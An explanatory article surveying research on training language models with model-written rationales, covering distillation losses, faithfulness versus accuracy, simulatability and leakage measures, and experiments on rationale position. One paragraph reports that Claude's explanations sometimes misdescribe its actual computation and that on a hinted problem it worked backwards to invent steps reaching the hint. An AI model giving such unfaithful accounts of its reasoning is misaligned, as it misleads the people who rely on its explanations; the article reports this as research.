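# Learning from explanations written by language models: faithfulness, accuracy and usefulness of rationales as training data

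## What it means to train a model on explanations

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers set those probabilities by training the model on example texts, and since about 2022 other language models have written a growing share of these examples. Many of the model-written examples are explanations, which consist of a question, a rationale that gives reasons or steps, and then an answer. The model that writes the rationale is called the teacher and the model that trains on it is called the student, though the two may be copies of the same model. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation.

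Whether the rationale has to be true is a separate question from whether it has to reflect how the teacher reached its answer. Settling either question takes experiments, and those experiments make sense only once we know what the training does.

### From a question to a training example

*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) describes a method that much later work follows. The teacher, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, received a question and the phrase "Let's think step by step", then wrote a rationale and a final answer. An automatic correctness filter removed every example whose final answer differed from the known one. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining examples then trained the student, a model with 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters, to answer the question by producing the rationale followed by the final answer.

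The filter checks only the final answer. Ho and colleagues warn that a right answer does not ensure a right rationale, especially in multiple-choice tasks. In their results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the teacher scored 53.6% where guessing gives 50%, so a right answer there is weak evidence that the rationale is right.

Write x for the question, y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the rationale and answer, and θ for the student's adjustable parameters. Fine-tuning lowers the loss

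$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

which is the token-by-token form of the objective that Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) give in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. At each position the student gets the question and the teacher's text up to that point, and puts some probability on the token that the teacher wrote next. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training nudges θ so that these costs shrink.

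The loss does not depend on whether the explanation is true. If the teacher wrote "4 × 6 = 25", the loss falls as the student makes "25" more probable after "4 × 6 =". Whether the student would then answer 25 when asked for the product in another setting depends on how it generalises, which the loss does not measure. Training rewards the student for reproducing the text, even if its behaviour elsewhere does not reflect what the text claims.

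The formula also treats the teacher's wording as the only right wording. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoFT* that a teacher's text is one of many valid continuations, yet fine-tuning pushes the probability of each of its tokens towards 1. A long rationale also leaves the answer with little weight in the loss. If the rationale has 300 tokens and the answer has three, the answer makes up about 1% of the positions counted. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) correct this imbalance in *Beyond the Answer* by adding a second loss on the answer alone. Tests, however, usually score only the answer. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) start their theory in *CoT Information* from this mismatch between what is scored in training and in testing.

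### Faithful, accurate, persuasive, useful

People call an explanation good for largely unrelated reasons. A rationale is faithful if it reflects what determined its author's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and complained that researchers kept conflating the two. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, applied the distinction to language models' explanations of their own answers, which sound sensible whether or not they describe the computation that produced those answers.

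"Persuasive" is the better word when the reader may be another model. A persuasive rationale makes a reader or judge more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it is right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines the term in nearly the same way. An accurate rationale contains true statements and steps that follow. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Oana-Maria Camburu's definition of faithfulness, which includes a warning not to confuse it with accuracy, because an argument for an answer can be correct regardless of what the model did. A useful rationale makes a student better at the task after training than the answer alone would.

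Suppose a teacher model is asked how many pens a shop has left if it starts with 4 boxes of 6 pens and sells 9. The correct answer is 15. Suppose also that we know how the model reached its answer, which we rarely do in practice.

| Invented rationale | How the teacher got its answer | The one property it has |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers are 4, 6 and 9. Their sum is 19, so 19 pens are left. | It added every number in the problem | Faithful |
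| The number left is the n for which n + 9 = 4 × 6, so n = 15. | It copied 15 from a note in its prompt | Accurate |
| Four boxes hold 24 pens. Selling 9 means opening two boxes, and opened boxes no longer count as stock, so 24 − 12 = 12 pens are left. | It copied 12 from a user's guess | Persuasive |
| 4 × 6 = 25 pens. 25 − 9 = 15 pens are left. | It copied 15 from a note in its prompt | Useful |

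Persuasiveness and usefulness depend on the audience, so the table makes some assumptions about readers and students. The second rationale's reader dislikes algebra and is not persuaded, and its student can already solve such problems and learns nothing from it. The last rationale's student multiplies correctly but has been adding up every number in a problem. This student can still learn from the rationale, despite its two arithmetic errors, to multiply when a problem involves boxes and subtract when it involves sales. The correctness filter would keep this rationale and drop the only faithful one of the four.

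The faithfulness of a model's explanations can vary from question to question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59 using one path of computation that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that determines the last digit. Yet its explanation of how it got 95 describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is correct arithmetic but not a faithful account of its computation. For the square root of 0.64, Claude's internal activity did match a step it wrote down. On a hard cosine problem with a hinted answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to the hint.

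Anthropic needed hours of human effort per prompt to see this much, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Most researchers therefore use indirect tests of faithfulness, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes rest on differing assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of explanations are not a suitable test because they measure plausibility. They also argue that an explanation's practical benefit doesn't show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users make better decisions but learn nothing from the highlights about how the system decides. Similarly, a student model's improvement after training on rationales is not evidence that the rationales were faithful.

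Usefulness at least has a direct test. Li and colleagues define it as a difference between two training runs:

$$\text{utility} = M(\text{trained on rationales and answers}) - M(\text{trained on the same answers alone}),$$

where M is a score on some chosen test and both runs share the starting model, the questions and the schedule. The choice of test can reverse the verdict. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several documents. Answers alone raised its score there from 34.2% to 56.2% but lowered it on a related benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 51.6% to 47.9%. Training on the model's own correct rationales gave 42.6% and 52.1%. The rationales look harmful by 13.6 points on the first test and helpful by 4.2 on the second, though these two runs differed in more than the presence of rationales.

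A student trained on explanations can also outperform one trained only on answers and still be worse than it was before that training. Kajitsuka and colleagues added the original student, before distillation, to an earlier comparison on mathematics benchmarks and found that most of the distilled students did worse than it. But distillation usually helped on reasoning tasks chosen because teachers far outscored students.

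### Why the answer alone is thin supervision

In the pen problem, 4 × 6 − 9 gives 15, and so does 6 + 9. A student that has learned to add the last two numbers therefore gets the right answer, and only other examples can show that its rule is wrong. A rationale that mentions 24 shows this within the same example, because the student's rule never produces 24.

Altabaa and colleagues quantify this observation. To push the share of wrong answers below ε from answers alone, a learner needs a number of examples that grows as d/ε, where d measures the size of the family of possible rules, because a rule that errs on a fraction ε of questions is exposed only about once in 1/ε examples. When the examples also show steps, ε is replaced by the smallest value of −log p among all rules whose answers are wrong more often than ε, where p is the probability that a rule matches the true one in both answer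 and steps. Suppose that every rule with more than 1% wrong answers also produces different steps from the true rule on at least half of all questions. The value that replaces ε is then at least 0.69 instead of 0.01, and the bound on the number of examples drops by a factor of about 70.

Training on the intermediate steps can help more when the chain of steps is longer. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies a rule that produces one token at a time for T steps and ends on the answer. If the learner sees only the answers, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to T, or at almost any slower rate, depending on the family of rules. The number does not depend on T when the learner sees all T tokens, provided the family has finite VC dimension, a standard limit on how many labellings of the data its rules can fit.

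The theorem assumes that the tokens shown to the learner are the computation that produces the answer, so they are faithful by construction. A rationale written by a language model may not match the computation that produced the model's answer, and the proof does not cover that case.

A model trained on correct steps may still fail to learn the procedure behind them. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) trains a simplified attention model on K successive updates of gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate little by little, for each of M regression tasks with D unknowns and L data points. The model learns a single update and applies it repeatedly. In the limit of large problems, it reproduces gradient descent exactly, well past the K steps it saw, once (M/D)(K − 1) exceeds both 1 and D/L. The formula uses K − 1 because the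 first update starts from zero and contains no information about the part the model has to learn. Below that threshold, the model's errors can add up or multiply as it continues. When there are fewer data points than unknowns, extra training steps can make long runs worse before making them better.

Results in practice are mixed. In experiments by Ho and colleagues, the largest student model did better when trained on rationales than on answers alone in seven of twelve tasks. With rationales it scored 33.3% on the arithmetic set MultiArith, against 15.0% with answers alone, and 60.4% against 14.4% on questions about dates. On the multiple-choice set CommonsenseQA, however, it scored only 56.8% with rationales, against 76.2% with answers alone. The two runs are not fully comparable, because the filter removes questions from the rationale run that the answer-only run keeps. Using more rationales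 per question helped a good deal, and with up to 64 the MultiArith score rose to 53.3%.

### What a rationale might pass on

A gain in accuracy does not show what the student learned from the text. The student may have learned intermediate facts, such as the 24 pens in stock before the sale, or it may have learned a procedure. In an example from Altabaa and colleagues, the rationale finds the larger of 8.9 and 8.10 by rewriting 8.9 as 8.90 and comparing digit by digit, a procedure that works for any pair of decimals. The gain may also come from style, such as the layout, the length or a habit of checking the result.

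Training on rationales could also help a student in two ways that don't involve reasoning. A model runs its whole network once for every token it writes, so a student that writes a rationale first gets extra computation before it answers. The rationale may also help only because its key words link the question to the answer, which they would do in any order.

Experiments can distinguish these possibilities. Changing 24 to 25 should hurt a student that learns facts and barely affect one that learns the procedure. If only the hint matters, scrambled rationales should work as well as coherent ones. If only the extra computation matters, meaningless filler should be enough. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tested filler by training GPT-2, a small early model, to write a run of empty tokens before the label. Accuracy rose until about 11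 tokens, flattened and then fell, and never reached the level achieved with real rationales. Extra computation therefore accounts for part of the benefit in that setting, and the rest comes from something in the words.

### From human explanations to reasoning traces

People wrote the first large collections of explanations. In 2018, e-SNLI added human-written explanations to a corpus of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. It also trained models to use these explanations and to write their own. Human-written explanations are expensive, and in 2022 several groups had models write them instead. Ho and colleagues trained small models on rationales from a large one, while STaR trained a model on its own rationales. Most rationales from this period were only a few sentences long and led straight to the answer.

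Since 2025, the typical rationale has been a reasoning trace, a long text with attempts, checks and corrections before the answer. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists Sky-T1, s1K, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThoughts among the datasets that established the approach, with models such as DeepSeek-R1 as teachers. Developers also use it in production. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes fine-tuning on traces from mathematics, coding, dialogue and tool use after light filtering for bad formatting, repetition and language switching. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, was verbose and sometimes never stopped writing until its developers also trained it on a teacher's token probabilities. Jing and colleagues describe the same method for agents, where the text records tool calls and recoveries from error. Some teachers return an answer without the trace behind it,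 so researchers now create one. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) expands a teacher's brief steps through follow-up questions and discards examples with unresolved contradictions. *TraceForge* (2026) trains a separate generator to write a trace that fits the teacher's question and answer. That generator has no access to how the teacher reached its answer, so the trace may differ from the teacher's own reasoning.

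## Measuring how much an explanation tells a learner

Li and colleagues' utility score compares two students by how often each gives the right answer. Earlier, *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compared students by how often each gives the same answer as the teacher, whether or not that answer is right, so a good explanation by this measure is one that helps the student predict the teacher's answers.

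A university admissions committee illustrates the idea. An applicant can study past applications and decisions to guess how the committee will treat new ones. If the applicant guesses better when the committee also gives a reason for each past decision, the reasons contain useful information. A reason such as "We received far too many applications" would not help the applicant make those guesses.

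### Explanations in training, none in the test

Two students train on the same questions and the same teacher answers, and one of them also gets the teacher's explanations. Neither gets explanations in the test. A student's agreement with the teacher is

$$A(S, T) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbb{1}\{S(x) = T(x)\}\big],$$

the share of unseen inputs x on which student S and teacher T give the same answer. The value of the explanations is the difference

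$$A(S_{\text{answers and explanations}},\, T) - A(S_{\text{answers alone}},\, T).$$

A teacher model could get a perfect score if its "explanation" contained all its parameters, so Pruthi and colleagues allow only forms that people can read. In their experiments, the explanations are highlighted words rather than sentences. The main student, BERT-base, is a small model that classifies text but does not write it, so it needs a special training method to use the highlights. Attention regularisation adds a penalty to the loss when the student's attention weights, which set how much it draws on each word, differ from the teacher's highlights. In multitask learning, the student also learns to predict which words the teacher highlighted.

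The first teachers were people, who marked the passages in film reviews that would encourage or discourage a viewer. For question answering, they linked phrases in the question to phrases in a text that refer to the same thing. A third training method, attention alignment, uses these links to reward the student for attending from one phrase to its partner.

| Task | Training examples | Answers alone | Multitask learning | Attention regularisation | Attention alignment |
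|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy, %) | 600 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 81.5 | – |
| | 900 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 83.1 | – |
| | 1,200 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 | – |
| Question answering (F1, a measure of word overlap) | 500 | 28.9 | 29.7 | 31.2 | 37.3 |
| | 1,500 | 43.7 | 42.7 | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| | 2,500 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 52.6 | 54.0 |

In the sentiment task, a student trained on 600 reviews with highlights did as well as one trained on 1,200 without them, but this required attention regularisation. With multitask learning, the same 600 sets of highlights made the student slightly worse. The score therefore depends on how the student uses the explanation as well as on the explanation itself.

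As a control, Pruthi and colleagues corrupted the human highlights by removing each marked word with a probability that they raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, training a new student each time. Students did worse as the probability rose, with a correlation of −0.72, which shows that the score responds to missing information. The test is weaker evidence about false information, because a person had chosen all the highlights that remained.

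Next, they replaced the human teacher with a BERT model that classified film reviews with 93.5% accuracy, and used seven automatic methods to each pick the 10% of words that mattered most to it. A BERT-base student trained on 1,000 examples without highlights agreed with the teacher on 91.5% of new reviews. Highlights based on the teacher's attention weights raised this to 93.9%, and random highlights lowered it to 90.6%. The researchers also tried highlighting the first tenth of the words when the teacher's answer was "positive" and the next tenth when it was "negative". These highlights would reveal every answer to anyone who saw them during the test, but the student saw them only during training, and its agreement fell to 82.8%.

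The code did help an older type of student, trained by multitask learning on 4,000 examples. This student agreed with the teacher 71.1% of the time without highlights, 75.8% with random highlights, 77.4% with the code and 79.5% with the best genuine highlights. Some of the gain here may therefore come just from having a second task to learn.

Explanations also help less when the student has plenty of data. With a question-answering model as the teacher, explanations added 7.9 points to a score of 25.0 when the student had 250 examples, 2.9 points to 52.6 with 4,000, and nothing with 16,000. In *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022), highlights from one standard method raised students' agreement with the teacher from 81.7% to 84.8% with 500 film reviews, but lowered it from 83.4% to 81.2% with 1,000. The researchers then adjusted the highlights themselves until students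 imitated the teacher better.

Pruthi and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over several kinds of student and amounts of data. Their rankings of the seven methods agreed only moderately across combinations of student and training method, with an average rank correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also tested human students. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the teacher's answers for 20 reviews without highlights. They scored 75.0% after random highlights, 69.0% after attention highlights and 68.0% after highlights from LIME, a popular method, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

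### When an explanation gives the answer away

A person or model that tries to predict another model's answers is called a simulator. The simulatability gain is how much more accurately it predicts them once it has seen the explanations:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}(\hat{y} \mid x, e) - \text{Acc}(\hat{y} \mid x),$$

where x is the question, e is the explanation and ŷ is the model's own answer, which may be wrong. The teacher-student test is one way to measure such a gain. More often, the simulator reads the explanation while it makes its prediction, and researchers have since used this version on frontier models' explanations of their own answers.

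In this version, the simulator can copy the answer from the rationale. If a rationale ends with "so 15 pens are left", the simulator can answer 15 without learning anything about how the model works. This is called label leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a set of explanations for CommonsenseQA, and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI. They don't consider leakage a fault, since a good reason for an answer often implies the answer, but they want to know whether the explanation is also informative.

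Their measure, called LAS, sorts the explanations by whether they leak. The simulator first sees each explanation without its question. If it still predicts the model's answer, the explanation counts as leaking. LAS is the gain among the leaking explanations averaged with the gain among the others, and each group has equal weight however small it is:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right).$$

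Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions, in which 900 of the explanations leak.

| | Questions | Predicted from the question alone | Predicted with the explanation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 540 (60%) | 900 (100%) | +40 |
| Non-leaking | 100 | 65 (65%) | 27 (27%) | −38 |
| All | 1,000 | 605 (60.5%) | 927 (92.7%) | +32.2 |

The raw gain is 32.2 points, but LAS is (40 − 38)/2, or 1 point. The whole raw gain comes from explanations that contain the answer. The others mislead the simulator and reduce the gain. This pattern is plausible because an explanation counts as non-leaking only if the simulator predicts the wrong answer from it, so misleading explanations end up in that group.

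Real scores show similar reversals. On CommonsenseQA, a simulator given human explanations predicted the human answers 90.1% of the time. When the explanations came from a model that wrote them after answering, the simulator predicted the model's answers 92.3% of the time. But LAS was 14.7 points for the human explanations and −1.3 for the model's, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Pruthi and colleagues doubt that averaging over the two groups solves the problem. If every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined. If all but one leak, that one counts as much as all the others combined. Suppose 999 explanations merely state the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy by 40 points. LAS is then −30, 20 or 70 points, depending on whether the remaining explanation hurts the simulator, makes no difference or helps it.

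The scores also vary with the random seed and the language model used as the simulator. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with different seeds, the model that had scored −1.3 scored 0.3 and 6.3. On SNLI, the sentence-pair task that e-SNLI explains, human explanations scored 4.3 with one simulator and −1.1 with another. Three of the researchers also acted as the simulator on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with the language model's (0.53), but the gains for individual examples correlated less (0.29).

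Crowdworkers' ratings did not track LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. Some later papers call the plain difference in accuracy LAS, without adjusting for leakage, so LAS scores from different papers may not be comparable.

### What has to hold before explanations help

Hase and colleagues also tested whether human explanations improve a model's accuracy. None of the four methods they tried changed it significantly. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021), Hase and Bansal try to work out why. In their classification, an explanation can be a target that the model learns to write, an input that it reads, or a prior that constrains what it may learn. Training a student to write rationales uses them as targets, while attention regularisation uses highlights as a prior.

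Hase and Bansal used explanations as inputs because earlier studies had found that using natural-language explanations as targets did not improve accuracy. Given a new question, their system searches the explanations of past training questions and passes the most relevant ones to a classifier. It never retrieves the new question's own explanation, because that could leak the answer.

A synthetic counting task makes it possible to control what the explanations contain. Each example is a sequence of 20 integers, and the label indicates whether one particular integer appears more often than another. In a sequence that begins 962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40, the 962 corresponds to two pairs of integers, (80, 40) and (17, 27), and the 1 selects the first pair, so the model has to compare the number of 80s with the number of 40s. The explanation is the list (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). There are 500 such opening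 numbers, with ten training examples for each.

A model trained on 5,000 examples got less than 65% right without explanations and more than 98% right with retrieved ones. Training on 50,000 examples without explanations raised accuracy to only 87.1%. Explanations can therefore improve accuracy more than a tenfold increase in data, at least in a task built around a hidden fact that they reveal.

By varying the task, Hase and Bansal arrived at six conditions for this kind of success:

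1. The explanation makes relevant hidden information easier to infer than it is from the question alone.
2. Some easily computed feature links explanations to new questions. When the researchers removed the opening number from the sequences, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
3. An explanation written for one question is informative about others.
4. The model knows, or can learn, how to interpret the explanation.
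5. The classifier is reasonably good before the search system starts to train.
6. The search system is reasonably good before the classifier starts to train.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook. In one experiment the explanation gave only the two integers to count, which a person might consider the clearest possible hint. The model scored about 75%, which it could have reached by answering yes whenever either pair met the test. With all four integers it scored above 99%, but only if the two pairs had sometimes disagreed in training. When they had always agreed, neither form of explanation led the model to the right pair. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as people do.

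They then tried the same system on three real datasets, e-SNLI, TACRED and SemEval. The task in the last two is to identify how two marked expressions in a sentence are related, for instance whether they name a person and that person's spouse. In nine comparisons across different amounts of training data, retrieved explanations changed accuracy by between −0.35 and +0.63 points, and no change was statistically significant. On the full e-SNLI set, accuracy was 91.1% without explanations and 91.4% with them. By comparison, going from 5,000 to 10,000 TACRED examples raised accuracy by 1.3 points without any explanations.

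Hase and Bansal conclude that at least one condition fails in these datasets, but they can't say which. TACRED and SemEval had only 169 and 203 explanations, so relevant ones may have been missing. Missing explanations can't be the reason in e-SNLI, which has one for each of its 549,367 training examples. One of its explanations is that not all babies are blonde. A pretrained language model may well have learned this already, in which case the first condition fails.

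These null results do not contradict the gains that Ho and colleagues later found on arithmetic and date questions, because Ho's students wrote out the steps before answering, which Hase and Bansal's classifier could not do. The conditions on search don't apply to such students, but the other three still do: the student must get something from the rationales that the answer doesn't supply, be able to interpret it, and be able to use it on other questions.

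Training on rationales can help a student more than training on answers alone when the test questions resemble the training questions, but less when they don't. Dai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 27 kinds of difficult tasks. On held-out questions of the same kinds, the version trained on rationales scored 54.2% and the version trained on answers alone scored 51.5%. On four other sets of questions, the version trained on answers alone scored 4.5 to 12.0 points higher.

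### When a judge and a student disagree

Prompting a large model to act as a simulator is much easier than training a new student for every type of explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) checked whether the two approaches give the same results. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The two questions in each pair are about the same Wikipedia passage. They had open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer both questions, and collected several types of explanation for the first answer.

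In the judge-based test, GPT-5-mini predicted the model's answer to the second question, with and without the explanation of the first. In the student-based test, two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model were trained to predict the larger model's answers, and one was also trained to predict its explanations. Both copies then answered the second question without seeing an explanation. The table gives the percentage-point gains in exact matches with the larger model's answers.

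| Explanation of the first answer | Llama, judge | Llama, student | Mistral, judge | Mistral, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, quoted | +16.9 | −1.0 | +9.9 | 0.0 |
| Influential sentence and word | +8.9 | −1.0 | +8.1 | +0.1 |
| Influential word only | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by a model | +1.7 | −0.7 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Model's own explanation, written after answering | +3.2 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +4.3 |
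| Model's own reasoning, written before answering | +24.0 | +15.3 | +18.4 | +3.3 |

Reasoning written before the answer helps in every column. The two tests give different rankings for most other kinds of explanation. For Llama, a quoted sentence ranks second with the judge but ties for last with the student. For Mistral, explanations written after the answer gain little with the judge but rank first with the student.

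The difference probably has much to do with what each simulator can see. The prompts that Hong and Roth print include both questions and the first answer, but not the passage. Any quoted sentence therefore gives the judge some information about the passage, and even a randomly chosen one raised the judge's score for Llama by 4.5 points. The student sees the whole passage during the test, so knowing which sentence mattered for a different question adds little.

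Leakage can also cross from one question to the other. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The judge was given reasoning that included the fact that the passage does not mention that office, and it switched from an invented date to "no answer". Such leakage does not explain the student's gains, because the student was given no reasoning in the test.

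The gains also depend on which model is the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from Llama's quoted sentences fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while the gain from Llama's reasoning stayed large, at 17.9 points. The student-based score is more relevant for choosing training data because it measures what the student retains once the explanation is no longer shown.

### A high score does not make an explanation true

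None of these measures tests whether an explanation is true. One of Hase and colleagues' examples asks where John found his old water hose, given that it was near his car. A model explained its choice by writing "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses." The explanation is false, but it gets the highest possible score for a single example because the simulator predicted the model's answer with the explanation but not without it.

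Scoring rationales by agreement with the teacher can even reward errors. For example, the teacher from the pen problem that adds up every number gives the rationale "The numbers are 4, 6 and 9. Their sum is 19." This would help a student predict the teacher's answers to other problems, but nearly all of those answers would be wrong. A correct rationale would teach the student to multiply and subtract, so the student would disagree with the teacher.

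A high score does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's own reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, but Qwen's reasoning improved them by 22.8 and Mistral's by 19.0. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the question that any competent reader could have supplied. Only the remaining 1.2 to 5.0 points might reflect how Llama in particular reached its answers.

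## Short rationales for small students: position, word order and key words

Natural-language explanations worked better as training targets between 2022 and 2024 than in the earlier studies that had discouraged Hase and Bansal. Researchers now had large models write short rationales and trained much smaller student models on them. Accuracy often rose, but not always because the student reasoned. In many tests the student did best when it gave its answer first, and the order of the words in the rationale then hardly mattered. Later work has found that much larger models can also gain from answering first and justifying afterwards. The word-order result has held up less well, and it does not extend to students that must reason their way to an answer.

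### A rationale the student never has to write

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, made writing the rationale a separate task. Their teacher, a 540-billion-parameter model called PaLM, saw about ten worked examples and then wrote a rationale and a label (the final answer) for each training question. It did not see the correct label. The students were T5 models with 220 million to 11 billion parameters. Each question reached the student in two forms, one with a prefix that asked for the label and one with a prefix that asked for the rationale. Training lowered the combined loss

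$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}},$$

where λ sets the weight of the rationale task. In the tests, the student received only the label prefix and answered at once. The rationales could therefore help only by changing the parameters that the two tasks share.

On ANLI, a difficult set of sentence pairs, a student with 770 million parameters outscored PaLM after training with rationales on 80% of the examples. The same student trained on labels alone did not match PaLM even with all the examples. On e-SNLI, a 220-million-parameter student trained with rationales needed only 12.5% of the examples to beat one trained on all the labels without rationales. The reduction was smaller on other datasets, where rationales reduced the number of examples needed by 75% on ANLI, 25% on CommonsenseQA and 20% on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems.

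With the full training sets, the gains in accuracy were modest except on ANLI. The table gives the 220-million-parameter student's accuracy in percent.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Rationale, then label, in one text | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Rationale and label as separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

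The SVAMP test has only 200 questions, so a gain of 2.9 points is about six questions. The middle row shows Ho and colleagues' method, in which the student writes the rationale before it answers. This method uses the same rationales as the bottom row, but it does not improve the ANLI score and slightly lowers the CommonsenseQA score. This was an early sign that small students may gain more from learning to write a rationale than from relying on one to answer.

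### Before or after the answer

Wadhwa and colleagues tested position directly by keeping the rationale and label in one text and swapping their order. The teacher was Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the students were the largest GPT-2 model, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, all with about two billion parameters or fewer. All three datasets were multiple-choice. CommonsenseQA has five options per question. OpenbookQA covers elementary science and has four options. QuaRel asks for comparisons, such as which of two surfaces is rougher, and has two options.

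The rationales were answer-conditioned, meaning the teacher saw the correct answer and wrote a justification for it. They averaged 36 tokens. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, the rationale begins "The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds".

The table shows GPT-2's accuracy in percent under all the main conditions. The lower rows give its accuracy with variations of the rationale, which are explained on the following pages.

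| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Random guessing) | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| Label alone | 63.1 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Rationale, then label | 67.2 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Label, then rationale | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Scrambled rationale, then label | 34.6 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| Label, then scrambled rationale | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| Label, then 15 key tokens | 71.3 | 74.9 | 71.3 |
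| Label, then the same 15 tokens, scrambled | 71.2 | 75.0 | 71.5 |
| Label, then key words chosen by people | – | – | 67.1 |
| Label, then 15 words similar to the label | 63.8 | 60.0 | 59.9 |

The rationale helped more after the label than before it in all nine combinations of student and dataset, by 0.6 to 9.0 points. On average it added 8.3 points after the label and 5.0 points before it. A single gap of one or two points is weak evidence on test sets of around 500 questions, but the consistency across all nine combinations strengthens the result.

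A student that gives the label first can stop there, so it does no more computation before answering than a student that never saw a rationale. The gain must therefore come from how training changed its parameters. Wadhwa and colleagues found evidence of this change by reading a provisional answer from each of GPT-2's 48 layers, using questions that all versions got right. In 80% of these cases, the right label had a probability above 0.6 by layer 32 in the student trained with the rationale after the label, by layer 39 in the student trained with the rationale first, and by layer 44 in the student trained on labels alone.

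Other researchers agree that small students do better with the rationale after the label, but disagree on whether putting it before the label helps at all. In *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained GPT2-Large on CommonsenseQA with answer-conditioned rationales from GPT-3.5. The student scored 52.7% with labels alone, 56.4% with the rationale after the label and 35.0% with the rationale before it. Ho and colleagues also found a large drop on this dataset when the student generated its rationale first. Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment is the exception, with a rise from 63.1% to 67.2% when the rationale came before the label.

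The wording of their rationales may explain it. All six sample rationales in their prompts for the teacher begin by naming the correct option, as the baseball rationale does. A student that imitates this style gives the letter of its answer by the fourth word, and the rest of the text justifies that choice. Even the "rationale first" student is then mostly answering first, so comparing the two positions reveals little about reasoning that comes before an answer.

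Chen, Zhou and colleagues attribute the harm in their own tests to mistakes in the student's rationale. A small model easily drifts off the subject, and its answer then follows the text it has just written. They also propose that putting the rationale after the label makes training concentrate on hard questions, because a student with the wrong answer has to invent a strange justification, which raises the loss. This second idea fits their training method poorly, because the student receives the correct answer before each rationale during training and so never has to justify a wrong one. The loss was higher on questions that the student got wrong, but this may be because rationales for hard questions are harder to predict.

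### Why word order matters only before the answer

The position of the rationale matters much more when its words are scrambled. With scrambled rationales after the label, GPT-2's score on CommonsenseQA fell only slightly, from 70.9% to 69.6%. With scrambled rationales before the label, it fell from 67.2% to 34.6%.

The reason becomes clear from how the student's probabilities factor. Let x be the question, r the rationale and a the answer. A student that writes the rationale first learns

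$$P(r \mid x)\; P(a \mid x, r),$$

and a student that answers first learns

$$P(a \mid x)\; P(r \mid x, a).$$

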